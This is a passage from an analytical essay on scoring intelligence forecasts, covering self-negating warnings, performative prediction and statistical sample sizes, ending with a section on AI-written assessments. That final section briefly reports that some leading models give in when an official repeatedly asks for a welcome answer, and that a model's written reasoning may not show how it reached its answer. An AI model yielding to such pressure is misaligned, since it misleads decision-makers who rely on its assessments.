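A third CREATE project, BARD, had small groups use software to build a shared diagram of causes and probabilities. Its developers found that these groups solved test problems much better than individuals working without the software. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the software from the effect of working in a group, and the problems were invented, with known answers. CREATE therefore produced good evidence that software can help people explain their reasoning, but not that the explanations make geopolitical forecasts more accurate.

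### What a good score leaves out

Tournament questions have much shorter horizons than most strategic assessments. Daily scoring also gives as much weight to the last week, when the answer may be nearly obvious, as to the first. Untrained volunteers working alone scored 0.23 in the first week of a question and 0.13 in the last. Superforecasters scored 0.125 in the first week, so their advantage did not come only from noticing news quickly, but most of those questions were still only months from closing. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, an early version of the rounding study, found that the benefit of precise probabilities did not depend on short horizons. This is somewhat reassuring, but no question in the first three years stayed open for more than 549 days. In Tetlock's earlier study, political experts forecasting long-term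 outcomes in their own fields were overconfident by more than 20 points.

IARPA's selection of questions also limits what the scores can show. It excluded events it considered less than 10% likely, which left out most of the unlikely disasters that governments most want warning of. A question with a clear outcome can also miss the danger it was meant to track. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates over time. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which made the answer yes. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. A policymaker worried about a clash between navies would have learned little from the forecast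 or its failure.

One official told Samotin and colleagues that forecasting tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful." Another argued that most major decisions do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. For some decisions, though, that difference matters. Suppose moving supplies out of a port costs $10 million, and an attack would destroy $30 million worth if they stayed. Moving them makes sense if the chance of an attack is above a third, so they should be moved at 40% but not at 20%.

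The complaint about usefulness is stronger when nobody has asked the question that matters. A sponsor can reduce this problem by breaking a large question into smaller ones. To assess whether China will invade Taiwan, it might ask about reservist call-ups, the size of landing exercises and purchases of emergency grain. Forecasters can be scored on each question, but someone still has to judge what the answers imply about an invasion, and the scores don't cover that judgment.

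The methods have had little effect inside the agencies. Analysts received Good Judgment's training module, but none of the 25 people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include forecasts from polls like Good Judgment's in a finished intelligence report. One analyst had assumed that the platforms were for bored colleagues "who did not have an actual job." Outside the intelligence agencies, the State Department's narcotics and law enforcement bureau tried Good Judgment's tournaments, and CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, published a case study of the trial.

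Many interviewees thought a senior official with a budget could change this, and one suggested putting crowd forecasts in the President's Daily Brief. Sixty percent supported requiring analysts to mention a relevant crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents feared analysts would treat this as a formality. But even a grudging explanation would leave a dated record of where the analyst and the crowd differed.

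## Warnings that prevent the event they predict

A self-negating warning leads to action that prevents the event it predicted. For example, if analysts write that a friendly government will probably fall, officials may send it money, and if the government survives, the forecast looks wrong. Of the yardsticks that Riehle compares, such a warning scores well on influence and badly on accuracy. IARPA's volunteers could forecast a war without making it more or less likely, since hardly anyone in power read their forecasts, but intelligence estimates go to people who can act on them.

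Kent, quoted in Marchio's book, wrote that intelligence officers given three wishes would ask to know everything, to be believed, and to influence policy for the good. If an intelligence office were believed and did influence policy for the good, many of the disasters it predicted would not happen.

Only some forecasts can prevent the event they predict. Levmore (2026) points out in *Capital Markets and Oracles* that icebergs do not respond to a captain's warning. A forecast of an iceberg's position can therefore be scored safely, but a forecast of a collision may prompt the captain to turn the ship and avoid it.

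### Brazil and India

In March 1955, US intelligence agencies suggested in an estimate that Brazil's politics would move further to the left. By the time they revised it, a moderate course had prevailed. Reviewers who compared the estimate with events attributed this to the army's influence in the government and a US decision to give Brazil substantial economic aid. CIA's *Minutes of Meeting Held in IAC Conference Room* (1957) show that the agency heads noted this review on January 8, 1957, as they approved the new Brazil estimate.

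Attributing the estimate's error partly to the army and partly to the aid does not show how much each mattered, or that the estimate prompted the aid. Washington may have had other reasons to give it.

A 1961 study of ten years of estimates on India came closer to describing a self-negating warning. The reviewers wrote that predictions may have been good when the agencies made them, but that a sharp change in US policy, after an estimate or perhaps even because of it, had stopped the event from occurring. Either way, a scorer can't tell from the outcome whether the prediction was good, but the estimate deserves credit for the policy change only if it helped cause it.

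In his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable*, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that analysis and decision interact rather than happen in sequence, and that many sources of error are paradoxes with no cure. The difficulty of scoring warnings that prevent the event they predict can do damage, but it is at least partly curable.

### What action does to a score

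In 1969, Smith described an estimate that correctly gives an event a 60% chance. The United States then does something, perhaps because of the estimate, and the event never happens. Smith wrote that the estimate was "100 percent right—or was it?" He added that such subtleties don't matter in real life, because if something that would "probably" happen doesn't, a senior reader who expected it will call the estimate completely wrong.

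The 60% was right as a forecast of what would happen if Washington did nothing, but too high as a forecast of what would actually happen, because there was always some chance that Washington would act. An analyst who writes only "probably" could mean either kind of forecast.

Suppose an analyst issues 100 warnings. Each is about an event that has a 70% chance of happening if nobody intervenes, and the analyst says 70% every time. Leaders act on 60 of the warnings and cut the risk of those events to 20%.

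| | Warnings | Events expected | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders act | 60 | 12 | 0.41 |
| Leaders do not act | 40 | 28 | 0.21 |
| All warnings | 100 | 40 | 0.33 |

If nobody had acted, 70 events would have happened and the score would have been 0.21. Action prevented 30 of them and raised the score to 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

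This analyst looks badly overconfident, because events given a 70% chance happen only 40% of the time. A manager who trusted the score might change every 70% to 40% before the forecasts reached the leaders. The leaders would then see 40% for dangers that have a 70% chance of happening if nobody acts, and would probably act on fewer of them.

### Whether the effect shows up in real forecasts

Lehner and colleagues call this the "paradox of warning" and treat it as a testable hypothesis, which seems right. They found no sign of it in their 144 forecasts, which were reasonably well calibrated. They argue that if the forecasts had substantially changed events, the good calibration would have been a coincidence.

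This is weak evidence about intelligence warnings. Eight of the ten documents came from private publishers, whose subscribers could do little about events in Iran or Sudan. The other two were the key judgments of NIEs, whose readers could act on them, but two documents are too few to support a conclusion.

Lehner and colleagues also propose a better test. Raters would sort forecasts into those that clearly affected events, those that may have, and those that clearly did not, then compare accuracy across the groups. If the raters judged impact without knowing how accurate the forecasts were, a statistician could adjust the accuracy scores for that impact. In the example above, this test would reveal the gap between 0.41 and 0.21. But leaders do not choose at random which warnings to act on, which makes any such comparison harder to interpret.

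### Forecasting the outcome after the reaction

Analysts could instead try to predict what will happen once their readers have reacted. In 1954 Herbert Simon, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes, as long as the outcome changes smoothly as the forecast changes. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had thought this was hopeless because, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts, he believed any economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself.

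Suppose that the chance of leaders acting equals the probability they read, so a 70% warning gets action 70% of the time. As before, action cuts the risk from 70% to 20%. If the analyst says $q$, the risk becomes $0.2q + 0.7(1-q)$. The forecast is self-consistent when this equals $q$:

$$q = 0.2q + 0.7(1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{0.7}{1.5} \approx 0.47$$

An analyst who says 47% will be perfectly calibrated, because across 100 such warnings leaders will act on about 47 and about 47 events will happen. If the analyst says 70% instead, leaders will act on 70 of the warnings and only 35 events will happen. The 47% forecast gets a better expected score (0.25 against 0.35, where lower is better), even though about twelve more events happen.

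The number is also nearly useless to a minister, who wants to know how great the danger is if the government does nothing (70%) and how far action would reduce it (to 20%). The 47% blends those two figures with a guess about what the minister will do. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) reaches a similar, more general conclusion. Forecasters can always find calibrated predictions of this kind, but the predictions are not always desirable, because people predict things like disease in order to cure them.

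Sometimes no forecast can be accurate, because leaders' response to it changes the risk. If leaders act on every warning of 50% or more and ignore anything lower, and acting cuts the risk from 70% to 20%, then any forecast of 50% or more will be too high and any lower forecast will be too low.

Machine-learning researchers study these problems under the name performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a cycle in which developers fit a model and its predictions then change the conditions it was fitted to. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) explains that developers may then retrain the model on the changed outcomes.

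A model's forecasts could therefore end up at 47% without anyone choosing that number. Suppose the model starts by forecasting 70%. Leaders act often, and only 35% of the events happen. Its developers retrain it on those outcomes, so its forecast drops to 35%. Leaders now act less, and 52.5% of the events happen. The next versions forecast about 53%, 44% and 48%, and later ones settle near 47%. Each round of retraining corrects an apparent error, but the resulting well-calibrated model no longer estimates how likely the events would be without action.

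### Warnings that help to cause the event

A forecast can also make the event it predicts more likely. In 1984 Helene Boatner, who headed the CIA's product evaluation staff, suggested that this had happened with Soviet missiles. The estimates of the late 1950s added to the panic over a missile gap, which led to a large American buildup. The Soviets responded by speeding up and expanding their existing programs.

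This would not excuse the missile-gap estimates themselves, which were far too high. If Boatner was right, the effect came later and helped make the forecasts of the mid-1960s far too low. Nobody can say how much of that underestimate it caused, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to catch up.

According to Garthoff, American estimators almost never considered that Soviet forces might be partly a response to American ones. He attributes this partly to their habit of seeing Soviet aims as mainly offensive. It also helps to explain why they thought it prudent to lean toward the worst case. They believed an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead the United States to build more forces than it needed. That reasoning fails if the other side sees the extra forces as a threat and arms against them.

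Self-fulfilling assessments can also remove the Brier score's reward for honesty. In an invented example, a government mobilizes in proportion to the risk of war that its analysts report, and its neighbor responds in kind. The risk is 10% if the analysts say 0%, and it rises steadily to 90% if they say 100%. The only forecast that matches the risk it creates is 50%, which has an expected score of 0.25. Saying 0% or 100% has a better expected score, 0.10. An analyst who cared only about the score would choose one of these extremes and have no reason to prefer 0%, even though it makes war much less likely.

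### Forecasts with and without action

The simplest remedy is to state what the forecast assumes. The Brazil estimate could have given a probability that the country would move left if the United States offered no new aid. The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* also recommends conditional predictions. It compares an ordinary forecast of a catastrophic risk to a shot at a target that moves whenever someone fires.

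If leaders act on a forecast that is conditional on no new policy, nobody can score it, so the most influential warnings drop out of the record. Analysts can avoid this by giving two probabilities, one for each choice. In the example of 100 warnings, they would give the event a 70% chance without action and a 20% chance with it. Scorers would use the first number in the 40 cases where leaders did not act and the second in the 60 where they did, for an expected score of 0.18. The two probabilities also show leaders what they would gain by acting, which is usually what they most want to know.

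Someone has to define "action" in advance, which is hard because governments are always doing something, and a stern phone call may or may not count as a new policy. Naming a specific measure would be better, such as a loan above a certain size by a certain date. If several measures were under discussion, analysts would need a probability for each, and most of those probabilities would never be tested.

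### Scoring only the warnings that nobody acted on

A scorer who has only the old, unconditional forecasts can set aside every case in which leaders acted. This works perfectly in the first example. The event followed 28 of the 40 warnings that leaders did not act on, which is exactly 70% and gives a score of 0.21.

It works because that example assumes every event was equally likely. Suppose instead that half of the 100 events had a 90% chance of happening without intervention and half had a 50% chance. The analyst cannot tell them apart and says 70% for all 100, which is still well calibrated. The leaders have other advisers and can partly tell them apart, so they act on 45 of the more likely events and 15 of the less likely ones.

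That leaves 5 serious dangers and 35 lesser ones. The expected number of events among these 40 is

$$5 \times 0.9 + 35 \times 0.5 = 22$$

or 55%. The analyst again looks overconfident, and the score of 0.27 is again worse than a coin toss. If leaders had acted mainly on the lesser dangers, perhaps because they were cheaper to prevent, the bias would have gone the other way. Then 85% of the remaining events would have happened and the score would have been a flattering 0.15.

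The two-number forecasts have the same bias, because leaders still choose which number gets tested. The bias disappears only if, among dangers given the same forecast, leaders' decisions are unrelated to how serious each danger was. A budget that ran out in September might come close to meeting this condition. Scorers could then compare warnings from before and after that date, provided the dangers did not change with the season.

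### Checking the facts behind a warning

Many warnings rest on claims that stay true or false regardless of what leaders do next. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and forced Moscow to remove them. A forecast that the missiles would still be there a year later would have been wrong, but photographs had already confirmed that they were on the island.

An analyst who warns of an invasion can likewise state separately that the other country has called up reservists, moved field hospitals to the border and set a date. Scorers can check some of these claims within days and others when archives open. The analyst then gets credit for a good warning even if diplomacy or deterrence prevents the war.

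An accurate report of military preparations does not show that the analyst drew the right conclusion from them. A country can move hospitals to the border for an exercise, and an analyst who always expects the worst may report every movement correctly. Very early warnings are also hard to check by looking for preparations, because a government that acts soon enough may stop the first preparations as well as the attack.

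### Sealed forecasts

Hiding a forecast also stops it from changing events. An analyst could give a sealed forecast to an outside body that opens it only after the deadline. Since no decision-maker sees the forecast before then, the analyst can predict the outcome without worrying about how anyone will react.

Hiding a serious warning from the people who could prevent a disaster would be indefensible, but an agency could publish the warning and seal a second forecast of what will happen once leaders have read it. In the first example, the event has a 20% chance if leaders act and a 70% chance if they don't. An analyst who expected leaders to act on 60% of warnings would publish 70% and seal 40%, because $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.4$. The sealed forecasts would have an expected score of 0.24, against 0.33 for the published ones.

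Part of that score would measure how well the analyst predicts the government's own decisions, which is awkward for an agency to grade. Sealing the prediction also only keeps leaders from acting on the prediction itself. They may still act if they read the same evidence in a newspaper or hear it from an ally.

Sealing would be most informative if an agency chose at random which forecasts to release. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the use of a predictive model as an intervention, like giving a patient a drug. With random assignment, as in a drug trial, any systematic difference between the released and sealed groups would be due to the release. An agency could do this without much harm for minor matters, such as whether a trade ministry will miss a deadline. The results might not carry over to wars and coups, where leaders pay more attention and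 have more to lose.

### "Our warning worked"

Some warnings do prevent the events they predict, so a bad forecaster can claim that any failed warning was one of them. In November 1950 the American agencies warned of a "grave danger of war" with the Soviet Union, whose strength relative to the West they expected to peak in about 1952. The next month they wrote that Moscow might already have decided on war. Garthoff notes that estimates in these years usually placed the dangerous moment a year and a half to two years ahead, and kept moving it later. The war never came, but the West rearmed heavily in the meantime, so a defender of the estimates could say that they had helped to prevent it.

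Evaluators can partly test this defense by checking the factual claims behind the warnings. In a memorandum of August 1950, the CIA credited the Soviets with 25 atomic bombs that they could use against the United States. According to Garthoff, the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons that year. This shows that the analysts were frightened partly by a stockpile that did not exist, but it doesn't prove that Soviet leaders had no thought of war.

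Analysts who excuse a failed prediction by saying their warning prevented the event may sincerely believe it. A chapter in a book from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence reviews experiments on hindsight and concludes that analysts overestimate the quality of their judgments. Someone who remembers a warning as clearer than it was will easily remember it as more influential too.

A log of the policy response would help if officials filled it in before the outcome was known. It should record who read the warning, what they had already decided, what they then did, and how much they expected their actions to reduce the risk. The CIA's old lists of estimates used in policy papers recorded much less. If the log shows that officials took no action, nobody can excuse a failed prediction by saying that the response to the warning prevented the event.

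Even when leaders acted on a warning and the event did not happen, the warning often deserves no credit. In the first example, leaders acted on warnings of 60 events, and 48 of those events did not happen. Action prevented 30 of the 48, and the other 18 would not have happened even without it.

The cases where leaders acted also can't be used to tell a good office from a bad one. Suppose a second office also says 70% every time, but the true risk is only 20% and action makes no difference. Leaders act on 60 of its warnings, and 12 of the events happen, the same as with the first office. The two records differ only in the 40 cases where nobody acted, with 28 events for the good office and 8 for the bad one. Ignored warnings are therefore the best available test of an office that claims its warnings work, even though leaders don't ignore warnings at random. An office that issues only a few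 serious warnings a year would need a long time to accumulate 40 ignored ones.

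## How many resolved forecasts it takes to judge an analyst

Ordinary forecasts that anyone can score are also scarce. In the 1970s, American officials kept a running score of one year's political forecasts, but half of the events never resolved. In a substantial share of the other cases, the event happened but not quite as the estimate had described it, or the prediction was a truism. A later official report called the exercise futile.

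### From judgments to usable forecasts

Mandel and Barnes could score 39% of the judgments from the Canadian office they studied, which is much better. But those 1,514 forecasts came from 15 analysts over nearly seven years, or about 15 per analyst a year. Some of the analysts presumably served for only part of that time, so 20 a year is a reasonable guess for a full-time analyst.

Some of those 20 forecasts won't matter to anyone. In November 1974, the Product Review Division rated 99 articles from the agencies' current reporting, and Marchio reports that it found more than half of them "marginal" or "filler." Most were short news items, so the figure is only a rough guide to strategic forecasts. If a similar share of strategic forecasts were unimportant, an analyst would produce about ten important, resolvable forecasts a year. Senior readers may use even fewer. Smith thought they tended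 to judge the whole output by the two or three estimates that made an impression on them.

### Why the answer can be 500

Suppose analysts A and B forecast the same events, each of which has an 80% chance of happening. A always forecasts 80%, and B always forecasts 70%.

| | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | B's score minus A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (80% of the time) | 0.04 | 0.09 | +0.05 |
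| Event does not happen (20%) | 0.64 | 0.49 | −0.15 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.17 | +0.01 |

B is worse by 0.01 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.08, eight times as large. Averaging over $n$ independent questions divides that standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$.

Researchers usually want a test that reports a difference between equally good forecasters only 5% of the time, and that detects a real difference of a given size 80% of the time. The second figure is the test's power. To meet both standards, the true difference must be about 2.8 times the noise that remains after averaging, so

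$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.08}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 500$$

An analyst with 20 resolvable forecasts a year would need 25 years.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula:

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the average difference to be detected and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference on one question. The two $z$ values are 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, show that if an event's true probability is $q$ and two people forecast $a$ and $b$, then $\sigma^2 = 4q(1-q)(a-b)^2$. When one of them states the true probability and the other is off by $d$, the average difference is $d^2$, and the formula becomes

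$$n \approx \frac{31.4\,q(1-q)}{d^2}$$

Halving the error therefore quadruples the number of questions.

| B says (truth is 80%) | Independent questions needed | Years at 20 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2,010 | 100 |
| 70% | 502 | 25 |
| 60% | 126 | 6 |
| 50% | 56 | 3 |

Three years of forecasts are enough to identify an analyst who always says 50%, but not one who is slightly too timid. By the same formula, the 99 forecasts in the study of the classified prediction market would be enough only if B were off by about 22 points.

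Real comparisons are usually harder, because neither forecaster knows the true probability. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov consider events with even odds on which a forecaster and a market differ by 15 points. If the forecaster is better by 0.01, it takes about 1,400 questions to show this, even with a more lenient test that looks only for an improvement on the market. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used simulations to show that a forecaster whose probabilities were off by 6.5 points on average would still beat a perfect one in about 24% of 50-question contests.

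Contests among AI forecasters have the same limit. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament to test whether language models forecast better after discussion. All four effects it observed were smaller than the study could reliably detect.

The 5% standard may be too strict for some decisions, though. After one year and 20 questions, A has the better score 63% of the time, B 20% of the time, and they tie in the rest. After five years, A is ahead 87% of the time. A manager who only has to choose one of them to write the next estimate should choose the one with the better record, long before 500 questions have resolved. Firing B would need more evidence. If a manager tests 15 equally good analysts at the 5% level, there is roughly an even chance that luck will make at least one look significantly better or worse than average.

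### When one war decides many answers

These numbers assume independent questions, which an analyst who covers one region rarely has. Suppose the region has a 20% chance of war this year, and A and B each forecast 20 events that war would disrupt, such as a summit, a pipeline opening and the return of foreign airlines. Each event has a 95% chance of happening in peacetime and a 20% chance in a war, so its overall chance is 80%. As before, A says 80% and B says 70%.

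A beats B by an average of 0.04 a question if peace holds but loses by 0.11 if war breaks out. B will almost certainly look much better in a war year, even though B's forecasts were worse in every case.

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping increases the number of questions needed:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of questions in a group, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of any two of them. In this example $m$ is 20 and $\rho$ is 0.56, so the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.56$, or about 11.6. The analyst's 20 questions therefore provide less information than two independent ones would, and the number of questions needed rises from 500 to nearly 6,000.

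*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI coding tools, ran each task 13 times and found design effects from 2.4 to 12.4. With a design effect of 12.4, 13 results provide only slightly more information than one independent result. An intelligence office would have to estimate its own correlations from past forecasts, and they would probably be higher for a desk that covers one conflict than for one that covers a continent.

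Correlated questions also reward gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of many questions that depend on an election with even odds. A forecaster who answers them all as if one candidate were certain to win has a 50% chance of an excellent score. An honest forecaster, who allows for both results, is less likely to come first. The paper recommends testing forecasters over several periods, with a new forecasting date for each, so that a single election or war affects only one period. Testing a human analyst this way means waiting several more years.

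### Rare events

Many of the judgments that matter most to a government concern events that probably won't happen. Suppose a country has a 5% chance of being invaded this year and an analyst says 1%. On average this error adds 0.0016 to the Brier score for that question, about a sixth of what B loses by saying 70% instead of 80%. But if preparations that cost $3 billion would save $100 billion in an invasion, they are worth paying for at 5% and not at 1%. A government that believes the analyst would skip them and lose $2 billion on average.

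At the usual standards, it would take about 930 independent questions to detect this error. Paleka and colleagues give an example of how an average can hide it. Half the questions in a set concern events with even odds, and half concern events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others, for an average Brier score of 0.125, where lower is better. A second knows nothing about the rare events but improves the score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.10. An agency that promoted people by Brier score would therefore promote the second forecaster, who cannot predict rare events such as wars.

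The logarithmic score, another common measure, penalizes a forecaster much more than the Brier score does for giving a low probability to something that happens. Saying 1% when the true probability is 5% adds an average penalty of 0.041, compared with 0.026 for saying 70% when the true probability is 80%. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the logarithmic score alongside the Brier score and calibration. However, detecting the 1% error takes about 600 questions, and a single forecast of 0% for an event that happens makes the score infinitely bad.

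An agency could also give important questions more weight, as long as it set the weights in advance. Weighting makes the score more relevant but noisier. If one of 20 otherwise similar questions counts ten times as much as each of the others, the score is only about as reliable as an average over seven equally weighted questions.

### What could shorten the wait

The simplest way to get more forecasts is to judge offices instead of individuals. An office of 25 analysts who each make 20 forecasts a year produces 500. That could be enough to show within a year whether the office beats a standard forecast of the same events, such as a base rate or a market price, by the margin in the example. Pooling assumes that the analysts are similar, or that the agency cares more about the office than about its members. Good forecasts by colleagues can mask a poor analyst's results, and one war can still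 determine much of the office's score for the year.

Asking everyone the same questions helps even more. An unlikely outcome worsens both analysts' scores, so much of the luck cancels out when their scores are compared. The figure of 500 already assumes shared questions. If A and B answered different questions, even equally hard ones, each would need about 6,500. But specialists on Sudan and China have few questions in common, and general questions may test their general judgment more than their expertise. The analysts must also answer without seeing one another's forecasts.

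When analysts answer different questions, comparing each analyst with a standard forecast, such as a market price, adjusts for difficulty only if that forecast is equally good for every subject. A price set by thousands of informed traders on a major election is much harder to beat than a price on a small country's budget, so the adjustment would favor the analyst who covers the small country.

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* proposes an adjustment that needs no outside forecast. It compares a forecaster's actual score with the score they should expect if their own probabilities were right, which is $p(1-p)$ for each question. Someone who says 95% should expect 0.0475, while someone who says 60% should expect 0.24, so easy questions lead to a stricter target. This works only if the forecaster's confidence reflects the difficulty. In the example, A expects 0.16 and gets 0.16, while B expects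 0.21 and gets 0.17. B beats the target by 0.04 only because B is underconfident. The base-rate user in the coup example would also meet the target exactly. The comparison can reveal overconfidence, but it shouldn't be used to decide who is the better analyst.

Splitting a large question into early indicators, such as reservist call-ups before an invasion, gives evaluators more outcomes to score and a shorter wait for them. This works only if the indicators track the danger and people who forecast them well are also good at forecasting the invasion. An analyst could be excellent at forecasting the size of landing exercises because the exercises follow a regular schedule, yet have no idea what the leadership will decide. The indicators also tend to move together, and ten of them with a pairwise correlation of 0.4 provide only about as much information as two independent questions.

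Checking whether an analyst's related probabilities are consistent is the only one of these remedies that requires no outcomes. Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and, in another paper written the same week, a 4% chance by the end of 2028. The second period includes the first, so its probability cannot be lower, and at least one of the forecasts must be three or more points away from the true probability. Mandel and Barnes cite a study in which adjusting small sets of related probabilities to make them more consistent improved both calibration and discrimination.

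Judging analysts by this check assumes that people with inconsistent probabilities also tend to be less accurate. But analysts can easily be consistent without being accurate. An analyst who says 10% by 2027 and 15% by 2028 passes even if the true figures are 40% and 50%. Analysts who know which answers the agency will compare can also edit the numbers until they agree, without thinking any harder about the invasion. To learn much from the check, an agency would have to ask the related questions separately and not reveal which ones it planned to compare.

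## What changes when the author of an assessment is an AI system

An analyst who makes 20 resolvable forecasts a year can need 25 years, or 500 forecasts, to build enough of a record to tell skill from luck. An AI system could make 500 forecasts in an afternoon. Intelligence agencies have begun to use such systems in their analysis.

### What agencies let AI do

*The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report by the American think tank SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, says that managers of analysts were still banning generative AI or limiting it to narrow jobs such as summarizing documents. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described much broader uses. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), AI will help analysts draft key judgments, edit text, compare drafts with the tradecraft standards and spot trends, and Ellis expects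 officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He promised that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but an analyst who starts from a model's draft of the key judgments has already handed over some of that thinking.

Ellis also revealed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no human was involved in writing it. The difference matters to an evaluator because a report that an analyst has corrected is partly the analyst's work.

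In June President Trump signed a memorandum meant to speed up the use of AI across the military and the intelligence agencies, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). It requires testing throughout and leaves agency heads responsible, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft. Other rules concern disclosure. An official sourcing standard covers how officers should cite AI-generated reporting, according to Federal News Network. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, tells readers when a product was made without human involvement, according to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*.

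ODNI's January 2025 directive *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* addresses bias in analysis by referring agencies to the same tradecraft standards that human analysts follow. Graders who apply those standards normally do not consider whether the forecasts came true.

Pfaff (2026) argues in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that current policy gives agencies no way to validate judgments that came from a machine or to audit its influence. This is difficult partly because AI affects how analysts frame a problem before they reach any conclusion. An analyst could rewrite every sentence of an AI's draft and still keep its list of possible explanations. Pfaff, who teaches at the National Intelligence University, wants analysts to disclose their prompts and mark what the AI contributed, and wants agencies to keep audit logs and review mistakes afterwards. Pfaff also maintains that AI cannot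 think, partly because language models describe themselves that way. This is poor evidence, but agencies would need to validate the judgments whether or not AI can think.

### Delegation and the end of the written paper

Several recent articles in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, discuss how intelligence work should change. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers cannot attend another government's meetings or watch terrorists plot, so an intelligence service collects and interprets the information for them. By the same reasoning, an analyst who has a model interpret the evidence delegates the work a second time. The policymaker, who cannot check the evidence firsthand, may then be relying on an analyst who has not checked it either.

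Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that agencies have to change the whole craft of intelligence, not just analysis, or risk becoming obsolete before they notice. Schlickenmaier had already predicted in *Agile Analysis* (2023) that written papers would soon be obsolete because customers increasingly wanted other kinds of help. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* likewise objects to using AI only to speed up the traditional sequence from collecting information to distributing reports. That sequence dates from a time when information was scarce and expert labor was concentrated in a few places.

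They may be right about what readers want, but evaluation would be harder without written papers. Abbot Smith could reread more than 80 Soviet estimates in 1958 because each was a dated document with a fixed text. If a minister instead questions a system whose answers change with every new piece of intelligence, nobody can score them later unless the agency saves dated copies.

The Cipher Brief's proposal partly deals with this. An AI system can log each step of an analysis, including the hypotheses it considered and how it weighed its sources, details that finished reports usually leave out. Such a log would help a reviewer see which documents the system opened and how it used them, although a model's written reasoning may not record how it reached its answer.

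### Numbers on demand

An AI system can put a probability on every claim in its report, so nobody has to work out afterwards what "probably" meant. For each warning, it can also give the probability of the event if the government acts and if it does not, with almost no extra work. Two systems can also answer all the same questions, which human specialists rarely can, so an evaluator needs far fewer questions to compare them.

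A vague forecast is still hard to score after an AI system attaches a probability to it. A model could put 85% on ODNI's forecast that Beijing will keep setting the conditions for unification with Taiwan, and it would be no easier to judge whether the forecast came true. People, or other systems, still have to write clear questions and decide what happened. An AI system can make more forecasts, but the number of events to test them against doesn't grow, so a thousand forecasts that all depend on the same war still provide little information about the system's accuracy.

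### Asking the same thing many times

A human analyst remembers earlier answers and will probably repeat them. If a new session with a model has no access to earlier ones, an evaluator can ask the same question many times in different words without this problem. The consistency checks described in the previous section are also harder to game, because the model cannot adjust its answer to match one it gave in another session.

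Suppose an evaluator asks in three different ways whether a ceasefire will last the year, and the model answers 20%, 30% and 40%. If $q$ is the true probability and $f$ is the model's answer, its average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\text{average of }(f-q)^2 = (\bar f - q)^2 + \text{variance of } f$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average answer, 30%. If the true probability is 10%, the gap between 30% and 10% contributes 0.04, and the spread of the answers contributes about 0.007. Averaging the three answers removes the 0.007 and leaves the 0.04.

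The evaluator can measure the spread in forecasts across wordings without waiting to see whether the ceasefire lasts. A large spread shows that the wording affects the forecast, which it shouldn't. A small spread is much less informative, because a model that answers 30% every time has no spread and can still be 20 points off.

### No career to protect

Many human analysts hedge because a clear mistake could hurt them, and some keep quiet for the reasons Curlee describes. A model has no job or security clearance to lose. It may still hedge, because it learned from text by people who hedge or because its developer rewarded caution. But a developer can change a model's training more easily than an agency can change its culture.

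The company that sells the model does have something to lose. The June memorandum directs agency heads to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" is inconsistent with administration policy, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Carahsoft's summary lists a ban on AI that embeds ideological bias, and this ban should discourage a company from slanting its model. But a company that feared for its contract might still make the model more agreeable, which would affect every report the model helped write.

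Pressure can also come from the reader. An official could keep asking until the model gives a welcome answer, without having to threaten anyone. The tests in *Intelligence Without Integrity* suggest that some leading models would give in.

### Nine months in service, five years to wait

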